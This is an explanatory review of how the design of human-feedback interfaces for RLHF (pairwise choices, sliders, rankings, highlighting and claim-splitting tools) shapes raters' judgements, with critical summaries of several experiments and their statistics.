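# How the design of feedback interfaces affects the people who rate AI systems

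## How human feedback is collected and what an interface can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare or score the outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Companies have used the method to turn language models, which at first only continue text, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also use the same kinds of judgement to find out which of two finished systems people prefer.

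People give each of these judgements through an interface, such as a chat window or a pair of video clips with buttons underneath. The interface determines what they see, which answers they can give, and what, if anything, they later learn about how those answers are used.

### From a click to a training signal

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to introduce a new dog to a cat. A rater (a person who judges AI outputs to help developers train or evaluate AI systems) sees the question and two answers. Answer A recommends a slow, supervised introduction. Answer B recommends feeding the animals side by side and cites a made-up statistic. The rater clicks on A, and the software stores the question, both answers and the choice. Researchers call this kind of judgement a pairwise comparison.

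After collecting many thousands of comparisons, engineers fit a reward model to them. This model takes a question and an answer and returns a number that predicts how good people would find the answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of these new answers, so any quirk in the raters' original choices can affect answers well beyond those they saw.

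The usual link between the scores and the clicks is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. For each comparison, engineers compute a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Engineers fit the model by adjusting it until the total penalty is as small as possible.

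This formula requires a single number to capture everything the rater cares about, including accuracy, tone and length, which rules out circular preferences, where most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. It also requires the rater's mistakes to become vanishingly rare as the gap between the answers grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice. With that correction, the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and the probability can never exceed 0.95, however wide the gap.

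The third assumption matters most for interface design. The formula has no term for which side of the screen an answer appeared on, how the question was worded, or how many comparisons the rater had already made that day. If any of these affects the rater's choice, the scores include that effect as though it were a property of the answers.

The formula can still describe real choices well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked the predicted probabilities against their raters' choices on other comparisons. The match was very close for a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and slightly worse for one also trained on judgements of harm. But a reward model can accurately predict people's choices even when those choices are poor. The same raters often preferred replies containing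 web addresses that did not work.

### Two comparison screens

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving them a score to aim for. Their contractors saw two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose between them (two other keys stood for a tie and for "can't tell"). They took three to five seconds per answer on average. The researchers instructed them to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. Contractors also received a short list of priorities for each robot, and had to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

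Some of these details seem to have mattered a good deal. Raters spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip at which judging time grew in step with length. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Training on those answers worked better than training on artificial answers computed from the task's own reward, apparently because the instruction happened to encourage useful behaviour. In the game Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so these are incidental observations, not tests of the interface.

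Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built a chat window to collect feedback. A crowdworker typed a message, received two replies, and clicked one of a row of buttons to show which reply was better and by how much. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest degree of preference and treated all the others the same. As a result, much of the care people put into choosing a degree had no influence on training.

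Crowdworkers used two versions of this screen. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Each choice also determined how the conversation continued, so the second version made conversations steadily more harmful. The researchers came to believe this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have people choose the better reply instead.

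Ordinary users now see similar screens. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the examples of ChatGPT occasionally offering two answers to choose from, the image generator Midjourney offering several pictures at once, and chat pages with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down under each reply.

### What a designer controls

A designer of any such screen has six main things to settle.

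| Element | What the designer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback mode | The kind of answer the interface accepts, such as a rating, a choice between two items, a ranking, a correction or advice | Pick one of two replies |
| Layout | Where the items stand and how much appears at once | Two clips side by side |
| Displayed information | What people see besides the outputs themselves | A source text next to its summaries |
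| Question wording | What people are to judge, and the labels on the buttons | "More helpful" or "more harmful" |
| Progress display | Whether people can see how much they have done and how much remains | A counter of finished items |
| News of what the feedback did | Whether people hear about, or see, any result of their answers | A notice that a new version has learned from last week's ratings |

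An interface's layout, wording and feedback modes interact. The survey form in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which asked people to compare examples of self-driving cars, omitted arrows and words such as "left" and "first" because they might favour one side. It also required people to state their confidence and give a reason before moving on, which added two more feedback modes and made every item slower to answer.

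There is little evidence on which choices are best. Lambert calls interface design for preference data "more of an art than a science" because researchers have done little to study how subtle changes affect the people using it. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) had already found that early RLHF work on summaries and chat assistants included little or no discussion of the reasons for its interface design.

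### Rating stored outputs and training a live agent

A rater usually labels stored outputs, and any training happens later, out of the rater's sight. A trainer gives feedback to a learning agent while watching it act. In the 2009 framework TAMER, for example, a person trains an agent by watching it attempt a task and rewarding or punishing what it does.

Live training suits tasks that an agent can learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that it is impractical for tasks like Atari games, where the agent needs thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to watch. They let the agent practise on its own while contractors rated a separate stream of clips. The agent kept improving, but a contractor who saw two seconds of play could hardly tell whether an earlier answer had made any difference. For about five weeks, Anthropic's researchers replaced the models in their crowdworkers'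 chat window roughly once a week. A crowdworker might have noticed the replies getting better, but not that a particular click had helped.

Both groups lacked a visible effect, meaning a change in the system that people can notice and connect to the feedback they gave. A trainer may expect such a change within seconds and be annoyed if it doesn't come, whereas a rater of stored outputs has little reason to expect one. Findings about one group therefore may not apply to the other.

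Just knowing that a system will learn from their answers can change how people respond. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people who believed they were training an AI changed their responses, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

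### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

To compare interfaces, researchers need a measure of the judgements each interface produces. Three measures are common, and they can favour different interfaces.

Accuracy is how often a rater's answers match a known correct answer. If raters are asked which of two summaries gets a date wrong, their answers can be checked against the source document. Many preference questions have no known correct answer, so teams often have researchers carefully label a small set of items and then check raters against these "golden" labels. Bai and colleagues found this hard to do with open-ended conversations, where every rater was judging something different.

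Agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. In a sample of about 320 of Anthropic's comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed roughly 63% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With chance at 50%, the Anthropic figure gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

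Gooding and colleagues used kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, to compare two screens for judging summaries. Six trained annotators at Google first picked the best of five summaries on a familiar screen, with an average kappa of 0.59. They then moved to a new screen that they had helped design, which could highlight matching words in the article and the summaries, and kappa fell to 0.46. But the task had also become more mentally demanding, because annotators now had to rank as many of the top summaries as they chose. They were also new to the tool, and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The pilot therefore does not show whether the highlighting helped or hurt. All six annotators praised the highlighting, including one who had never used it, which is a reason to be wary of relying on raters' opinions of an interface.

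Consistency is how well one rater's answers fit with each other. A rater who scores the same reply 80 out of 100 on Monday and 30 on Friday is inconsistent, as is one who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating items, rewording them and changing their order to see whether answers stay the same. In its experiments on two existing datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This large effect shows that the verdict depends on whose answers count, but not that the remaining raters were right.

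A rater can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with everyone else. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A group that always picks the longer answer will score well on both agreement and consistency, whatever the longer answers contain.

### Fatigue, frustration and distrust

Interfaces also affect how people feel about the work. Fatigue is a decline in effort or accuracy that comes from time spent on the task. For example, a fatigued rater might read both answers in full in the first hour but only their opening lines in the third. This may look like satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to move on, but a rater can satisfice on the first item if the task seems tedious or the pay rewards speed.

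Frustration is annoyance at being blocked from a goal, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how frustrated they are. Someone who corrects a robot's grip ten times and then watches it drop the cup again may be frustrated after five minutes without being tired. Distrust is a low expectation that the system will perform well or make proper use of what people tell it. A user who has caught an assistant giving wrong directions may check every later answer elsewhere without feeling tired or annoyed. A rest break might help someone who is tired but would do little for either of these people.

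### Collecting preferences as a form of survey design

Opinion researchers have worried about question wording and answer formats for decades, and some AI researchers now argue that RLHF developers should learn from them. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) made this argument about training and feedback data in general. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write more pointedly that "preference modeling is an act of survey design". In their view, developers have tended to assume that the interface either makes no difference or is already good enough to bring out stable preferences.

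Survey research gives reason to doubt that assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on some issues, as if they had no opinion to report. Other experiments found that people may choose A over B when asked to pick, but score B higher when asked to rate each one. If that happens with AI outputs, changing only the feedback mode could reverse a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that all feedback is like this. Comparing two concrete answers is often easier than stating a view on public policy, and raters probably do have a stable preference when one answer is plainly better. The risk is greater for questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

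The comparison with surveys also has a limit, because pollsters are not supposed to tell people what to think, while AI developers routinely tell raters what a good answer looks like. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as part survey and part content moderation, the work of deciding what a platform will permit. They argue that current practices fail to meet basic survey standards, including whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure and whose views the raters represent, and that they also make the rules about acceptable behaviour hard for outsiders to examine. For a designer, then, a shift in raters' answers is not always a fault. Anthropic wanted its crowdworkers' answers to change when it told them that lying is not helpful, but it would have had no such reason to want an answer to win because of its place on the screen.

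## An experiment with six ways of rating and ranking

A feedback screen can ask people to score one output, choose between two, or put several in order. To find out how much this matters, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had separate groups of people do the same tasks on six different screens. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the research is older. Its summaries came from a version of BART, a language model introduced in 2019, and it cites nothing published after 2023. People presumably take about as long to drag items into order now as they did then, but summaries from newer models may be harder to tell apart, which could make ties more common.

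### Six screens and two tasks

Ou and colleagues analysed data from 360 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Half adjusted summaries of news articles and half adjusted the colours of photos. Each person used only one interface and worked through three articles or three photos, so each combination of interface and task had 30 people.

| Interface | What people do | Are ties possible? |
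|---|---|---|
| Single slider | Rate one output | No |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two outputs | Yes |
| Several sliders | Rate several outputs, each on its own slider | Yes, by giving equal ratings |
| Strict ranking | Put several outputs in order | No |
| Ranking with ties | Put several outputs in order, with equal places allowed | Yes |
| Ranking with distances | Put several outputs into boxes on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent" | Yes |

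All six interfaces also let people answer "I don't know".

The ranking interfaces differ in how they treat gaps. If someone puts one summary in first place and another in fourth, with nothing in between, the software in the two ordinary rankings moves the lower one up to second and tells the user. In ranking with distances, it stays in fourth, so people can show whether one output is slightly or far better than another.

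In each round, participants judged the system's output, and the system used their answers to select what to show next. Participants were more like trainers than raters of stored outputs, because they could see whether the next summary was better.

### How an optimiser used the answers

Four settings controlled each summary, including its length and how random its word choice was. Five settings controlled each photo, including brightness and contrast. For the first four rounds, the software tried settings spread across the whole range. From the fifth round, an optimiser chose the settings, and participants could stop as soon as they were satisfied. The task ended automatically after 20 rounds.

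The optimiser used Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings when only a few trials are practical. If a participant rates a photo 40 at low brightness and 75 at medium brightness, the optimiser fits a curve through these ratings to estimate the rating at every brightness it hasn't tried and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. It may choose a setting because the estimate is high, or because the estimate is uncertain enough that the setting might turn out to be very good.

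This works directly for sliders, which produce numbers. Pairwise choices and rankings don't, so the optimiser first inferred a hidden score for each output, much as a reward model does. It then picked the new set of outputs whose top score had the highest expected value. For the three ranking interfaces, Ou and colleagues extended an existing method for pairs so that it could learn from longer lists.

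In the pairwise and ranking versions, the software discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, so they didn't affect what people saw next. The distances apparently didn't either, because the researchers describe all three ranking interfaces as using the same optimiser, which learned from the order of the outputs. Any advantage of ranking with distances must therefore have come from its effect on how people ordered the outputs.

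### Time and number of rounds

People took longer over each round when they had more to judge. Ou and colleagues give their timing results as statistical coefficients, which can be converted back into approximate times, assuming they measured in seconds:

| Task and interface | Time per round | Time per item | Rounds | Total per article or photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, pairwise choice | 40 s | 19 s | 7.0 | 4.6 min |
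| Summaries, ranking with distances | 67 s | 18 s | 6.7 | 7.4 min |
| Photos, pairwise choice | 7 s | 3.4 s | 9.5 | 1.1 min |
| Photos, ranking with distances | 22 s | 5.5 s | 9.0 | 3.3 min |

The ratio of time per round to time per item suggests that each list held four outputs. For summaries, people spent about the same time on each item whether they were choosing or ranking, probably because most of that time went on reading. For photos, they spent about 60% longer per item when ranking. Ou and colleagues write that pairwise choice didn't make decisions about each item significantly faster, but their own table contains a clearly significant difference for photos. (By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.)

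Participants who ranked several outputs per round needed roughly as many rounds as those who chose between two, so they saw about twice as many outputs and spent considerably longer before they were ready to stop. For photos, the whole process took about three times as long. This is disappointing for ranking, since the extra answers in each round should have helped the optimiser find a good result sooner.

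The single slider did worst. In both tasks, people who used it went through more rounds than those who used pairwise choice or several sliders, possibly because they had nothing on the screen to compare with. A person who rates a photo 70 has to remember what they rated 70 three rounds ago, and may well have changed standards since. But a single slider also gives the optimiser only one number per round, and the optimiser for sliders differed from the one for pairs, so the extra rounds may have had little to do with memory.

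### Ties and "I don't know"

A tie means that someone has compared two outputs and likes them equally, while "I don't know" means that they have not reached a judgement, perhaps because one photo has better contrast and the other better colours.

Strict ranking did not allow ties but kept the "I don't know" option. For summaries, a typical participant using strict ranking chose "I don't know" about once per article, compared with about once every six articles for participants who could rank outputs equally. People who liked two summaries equally probably chose "I don't know" instead of making up an order because they had no accurate way to report a tie, though Ou and colleagues did not investigate their reasons. For photos, the rate was about twice as high without ties, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

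A developer who forbids ties to get clearer preferences may therefore get missing answers instead. The developer also can't tell whether an "I don't know" means that the outputs are equally good or that the person couldn't judge them. If someone likes two settings equally, there is little reason for an optimiser to keep comparing them, but if someone can't judge them, it might try a clearer contrast. Ou and colleagues suggest that future optimisers could use this difference.

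Ranking with distances produced the most ties. Each article had about seven tied pairs, compared with about three in ordinary ranking with ties. For photos, the figures were about nine and two. This makes sense given the labelled boxes, since two summaries that both seem "Excellent" go in the same box.

Ou and colleagues also report more ties in rankings than in pairwise choice, but that comparison is misleading because ranking a list of four gives six chances for a tie in every round, one for each pair, while a two-way choice gives only one. As a share of all pairs, ties between summaries were more common in pairwise choice (roughly 25%) than in ranking with distances (roughly 17%). For photos, the share was about 6% in pairwise choice and 17% in ranking with distances.

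### The case for ranking with distances

The researchers recommend ranking with distances when people can answer only a limited number of questions. They prefer pairwise choice when speed matters most, and they advise against the single slider for repeated judgements.

Some of their results support the first recommendation. People gave few "I don't know" answers with this interface. Those who worked on photos also felt their feedback was clearer, rating it 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 69 for pairwise choice. For summaries, there was no significant difference in how clear people thought their feedback was.

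Ou and colleagues combined four questions into a score out of 100 for how satisfied people were with the results. Ranking with distances did not differ significantly from pairwise choice on this score in either task. Their other satisfaction results are hard to use because the paper's text and table are inconsistent. For ranking with ties on summaries, the text gives an average of 73.7, but the model in the table gives 59.3 for the same group. The text also describes the difference between the single slider and pairwise choice on summaries as not significant, but the table gives a p-value below 0.001.

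The researchers' main argument is that ranking with distances led to higher "utility", meaning that people seemed to like the outputs more. Where people gave ratings, they measured utility with the ratings themselves, and where people gave an order, they used hidden scores that the optimiser had inferred. They write that ranking with distances did better than all the other interfaces in both tasks. But for summaries, their table shows no significant advantage over strict ranking (p = 0.78), ranking with ties (p = 0.39) or several sliders (p = 0.17).

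For photos, the table does show an advantage over the other two rankings, with p-values of about 0.03. That is weak evidence in a table with more than 70 tests, where three or four would probably fall below 0.05 even if the interfaces made no difference. The advantage over the sliders is much clearer statistically, but participants using the other interface chose labelled boxes, which the researchers converted into numbers from 0 for "Terrible" to 100 for "Excellent". People may simply have been more willing to put a photo in the "Excellent" box than to push a slider to the end.

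The interfaces differed little on more independent measures. Ou and colleagues counted how many words and phrases in each summary matched one written by a person, and the interfaces differed by less than 0.01 on each of these measures. Participants had been asked to make the summaries shorter, and the summaries did get shorter over the rounds, but they didn't get any closer to the human version. Counting matching words is a crude way to measure quality, so it might miss a real improvement.

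Another problem with the experiment's design is that the sliders, pairwise choice and rankings used different optimisers. Ou and colleagues found that each optimiser beat random search on artificial problems, but this does not mean they were equally good. If pairwise choice does better than a slider, either the question or the optimiser could be responsible. The comparison among the three rankings is fairer because they shared an optimiser, but it discarded ties, and ranking with distances produced the most ties.

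The second problem is that the researchers collected data from 635 people but analysed only 360. They excluded people who gave inconsistent personal details, for example, or who spent less than three seconds on a round of summaries or one second on a round of photos. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but losing 43% of participants could hide differences between the interfaces. If a tedious interface makes more people rush, excluding those who rush removes some of the evidence that it is tedious. The three-second minimum is also easier to meet when the task involves dragging four summaries into place than when it needs a single click.

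Ranking with distances therefore seems sensible for images if the added information from each screen is worth the extra time. The experiment gives much less reason to use it for text, and no reason to expect it to save time.

### How many comparisons a ranking contains

Ranking looks efficient because one ordered list yields many pairwise comparisons. If someone ranks five answers from A (best) to E (worst), the ranking implies that A is better than B, C, D and E, that B is better than C, D and E, and so on, for a total of ten comparisons. In general, ranking n items yields n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

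Suppose people need ten seconds per answer whichever screen they use. Choosing between two answers takes 20 seconds and gives one pair, or three pairs a minute. Ranking five answers takes 50 seconds and gives ten pairs, or 12 a minute, which is four times as many.

Under the same assumption, lists of four should give three times as many pairs. The approximate times from Ou and colleagues' experiment give a ratio of about 3.6 for summaries but only 2 for photos, where ranking took longer per item. These figures ignore ties because they count every pair as usable.

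The information in a ranking does not grow in proportion to the number of pairs, because the pairs are not independent. Once someone has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Five items form ten pairs, and ten separate yes-or-no comparisons could come out in 1,024 ways, but five items can be ranked in only 120 orders. A ranking also cannot show circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which might have been a useful sign that the person was guessing.

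One mistake in a ranking can also make several pairs wrong. A rater who misreads the worst of five answers and puts it first gets four of the ten pairs wrong. In ten separate comparisons, the rater would read that answer four times and could notice the mistake. A developer who treats the ten pairs from a ranking as independent judgements will therefore be too confident in them.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran into this problem with an interface for training simulated robots. It displays all the robot's recent movements as a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user picks two groups of video clips from the chart and says which group is better. If one group has five clips and the other has four, this answer implies 20 pairs. When the researchers trained on all the pairs,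 the robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour, so they kept only as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group, five in this example.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, giving 21 minutes of feedback with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparison. With groups, they produced 86.7% more usable pairs on average, and 10.8% of the pairs contradicted the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison. Robots trained on the grouped feedback scored 1,043 on average, against 648 for pairwise comparison, but with only ten people this difference could easily be due to chance.

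Kompatscher and colleagues also ran a simulation on six tasks, replacing the person with a program that made occasional mistakes. When they allowed each method the same number of pairs, comparing groups that the system had selected worked significantly worse than ordinary pairwise comparison. Each pair from a group comparison was less useful, so the method depended on having more of them.

Results improved when the program chose its own groups to cover the full range from bad to good behaviour. With equal numbers of pairs, this version scored slightly but not significantly higher than pairwise comparison. When the number of pairs was not held equal, it scored 69% higher. But the program chose its groups using the true score of each movement. Real users would have to estimate those scores by watching the clips, so they would probably do less well than the simulation.

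### Ratings and comparisons of language-model answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people give the same feedback when they rate answers as when they choose between them. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from the same year. The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5, for example, would win over one rated 4.

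For 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. Most of the conflicts involved a tie. In about 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, while in about 14% the formats produced opposite winners.

Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs, and direct comparison in 31%. The rating scale had only seven points and people rated most answers above 4, so two answers could easily get the same rating even when a person comparing them would have preferred one. Even when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

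Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of format, because people often disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Under the same half-point rule, agreement between ratings and choices is about 63%. The two figures were calculated slightly differently, but they suggest that switching formats caused little more disagreement than switching people.

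The feedback format may change what people pay attention to. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the one with more detail and found the other dull, while people giving ratings marked the detailed answer down because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. A few examples like this can't show how common the effect is. Ratings and comparisons conflicted mostly when the answers were similar in quality, where a small change in emphasis could change the winner.

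The researchers then tested whether the feedback format affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, using the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo to provide both because human feedback would have cost too much. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by the language model Alpaca to each of 553 new questions, and people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices.

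When people rated the answers instead of comparing them, the model trained on choices lost its advantage. The improvement was 5 percentage points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on choices. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the system trained on the same kind of feedback. Their evidence is reasonably strong for choices, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that evaluating with ratings favours the model trained on ratings. A developer who trains and tests with pairwise choices could still overestimate how much better the system would look to people who see one answer at a time, as most users do.

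### Mental effort

An interface that collects more information per minute may also take more mental effort to use, which researchers call a higher cognitive load. Participants in Kompatscher and colleagues' study found the group interface more useful and efficient than pairwise comparison, but harder to use. Even the participant who used the group interface to train the study's best-performing robot said that pairwise comparison was quick and less mentally demanding. All ten participants had experience in the field and spent half an hour learning the tools, so ordinary crowdworkers might find the group interface even harder.

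In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared the effort involved in simpler feedback modes. They had 144 people either teach a simulated spacecraft to land or help label photos. Everyone used four modes in turn: demonstrating the right answer, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of an attempt. In the spacecraft task, people marked the best part by selecting a section of a video with a slider; in the photo task, they selected the parts of the image that best supported a caption. The study did not include advice, where people tell a system what to do.

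People found marking the best part the hardest and most frustrating mode in both tasks, and it took them the longest. In the spacecraft task, they also rated choosing between two videos as harder than giving one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they were less confident in their answers. Choosing also took longer, as one would expect with two videos to watch.

Deciding whether a spacecraft has landed safely is much easier than deciding whether a photo deserves 65 or 75 out of 100, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Ou and colleagues' advice against judging one output at a time. A yes-or-no question may work well when people share a clear idea of success, and a comparison may help more when they don't.

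Koppol and colleagues had expected modes with more possible answers to require more effort, but people found demonstration among the easiest, even though they could type any word as a caption or steer a spacecraft in countless ways. They probably thought of one good answer straight away and never considered the rest. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to how hard a screen will be to use.

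Cognitive load is also difficult to measure. While giving feedback, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. In the photo task, they reacted fastest while marking the best part of an image, even though they rated this mode the hardest and liked it least. The researchers suggest that people spent so long on this mode that they had more time to watch the circle. A designer who relied only on reaction times would therefore have chosen it.

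## Splitting long answers into claims for comparison

Two 150-word answers fit on one screen, but a rater can only read one at a time. To compare them properly, the rater has to find where they differ, remember one answer while reading the other, and decide which differences matter most. A rater can skip part of this work and still record a choice that looks the same as a careful one.

### How people read two answers

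In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text on a comparison screen except the words around the mouse cursor, so that the cursor's path showed roughly what raters read and in what order. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness, and 300 people judged ten pairs each. The replies averaged about 135 words.

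People often made up their minds before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of a reply, and more in the reply they rejected (about 22 words) than in the one they chose (about 16). In 54% of cases they reread something, most often the reply they ended up choosing. They showed no sign of favouring either the first reply or the second.

Raters went back and forth between the two replies in about 18% of cases, and those who did were more likely to disagree with other raters. A close pair would probably lead to both more looking back and more disagreement, so this doesn't show that looking back causes worse judgements. Reading through a small moving window is slower than normal reading, so people may have skipped more than they would on an ordinary screen.

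### Highlighting words in summaries

Gooding and colleagues had already tried to make this kind of comparison easier with the highlighting tool in their 2023 pilot. Clicking a word highlighted it everywhere it appeared in the original article and the five summaries. Someone checking which summaries mentioned a company's debts, for example, could click "debts" instead of searching all six texts for it.

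The pilot covered 500 documents on each screen, with three judgements per document. The highlighting tool probably contributed little to the lower agreement on the new screen, because annotators hardly used it. They highlighted 1,836 words, or about 1.2 per judgement, and one person highlighted 509 of them. The annotator who never used the tool was the only one whose average agreement with colleagues did not fall, but with six annotators that may be a coincidence.

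On the new screen, how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it was related to how well they agreed, so a developer could record these changes to find summaries that are hard to judge and need another opinion. But the pilot had no correct answers to check against, so it could not have shown that highlighting improved judgements even if annotators had used it heavily.

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) tested highlighting on tasks that had correct answers. In the first experiment, 1,337 crowdworkers decided whether research abstracts fitted a topic or whether Amazon reviews were about books, and most saw text with some passages already highlighted. Good highlights made people faster on two of the three tasks but not significantly more accurate on any. In a more demanding version, highlights cut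 the typical time per abstract from 23 seconds to 13. Poor highlights lowered accuracy on some tasks.

When the researchers had software choose the passages, only 18% to 62% of its highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. Language models have improved a lot since 2019, but the experiment still shows that bad highlights can be worse than none.

### How DxHF compares two answers

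Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *DxHF*, an interface that breaks each answer into claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The design relies on an idea from 1970s research that people often judge more accurately when they break a difficult question into smaller ones.

Suppose someone asks how to keep houseplants alive during a two-week holiday, and a rater has to choose between these invented answers:

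- **Answer A:** "Houseplants brighten up any home. Water them well before you leave and move them out of direct sun."
- **Answer B:** "Water your plants well on the last day and cover them with clear plastic bags. Leave them on a sunny windowsill."

DxHF first divides each answer into sentences and uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to split them into claims. The second sentence of answer A becomes "Water them well before you leave" and "Move them out of direct sun".

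Another model then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation. DxHF shows less relevant claims in paler grey, so the remark about brightening up a home would appear paler than the advice on watering.

Next, the software looks for claims in the two answers that have similar meanings. It converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links claims whose numbers are close enough. GPT-4o writes a keyword for each link. With invented relevance scores, the result might look like this:

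| Claim from answer A | Keyword | Claim from answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Water them well before you leave (0.9) | Watering | Water your plants well on the last day (0.9) |
| Move them out of direct sun (0.8) | Sunlight | Leave them on a sunny windowsill (0.7) |
| Houseplants brighten up any home (0.1) | No link | |
| | No link | Cover them with clear plastic bags (0.8) |

The rater can see that the answers agree about watering and contradict each other about sunlight. Pointing at a claim highlights the related claim in the other list and the matching passage in the original text, which stays on screen beside the lists. The rater can also sort claims by relevance, or close the lists and read only the originals. At the end, the rater still makes one choice between the two whole answers.

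This is unusual for a feedback screen. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compared six interfaces, three of them for language models. Two of those three, from Anthropic and OpenAI, simply showed raters the text of the answers.

### The experiment with 160 people

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side screen in the same visual style. Some started with DxHF and others with the plain screen, so that practice would not favour either. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

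With DxHF, people chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% on the plain screen (p = 0.03). Guessing would give 50%. That gain of 4.7 percentage points is one more correct choice in about every 21 comparisons. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average, so each additional correct choice required a little over six minutes of extra work.

That may still be worthwhile. A developer could instead ask three people to use the plain screen and take the majority choice. If their mistakes were independent, this would raise accuracy from 61.6% to about 67%, roughly the same as DxHF. But it would require two more judgements per pair, which would add at least 20 seconds and probably much more, since the study excluded anyone who took less than ten seconds over a judgement. People also tend to struggle with the same pairs, which makes majority voting less effective than it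 would be if their mistakes were independent.

Shi and colleagues repeated their analysis without the judgements given the highest confidence rating, which left 138 people. The gain rose to 6.4 points (p = 0.006), and they concluded that DxHF particularly helps people who are unsure. The evidence for this is weaker than the p-value suggests. People rated their confidence after using each interface, and several said DxHF made them more confident, so it may have changed which judgements remained in the analysis. The researchers also don't report testing whether uncertain people gained more than certain ones.

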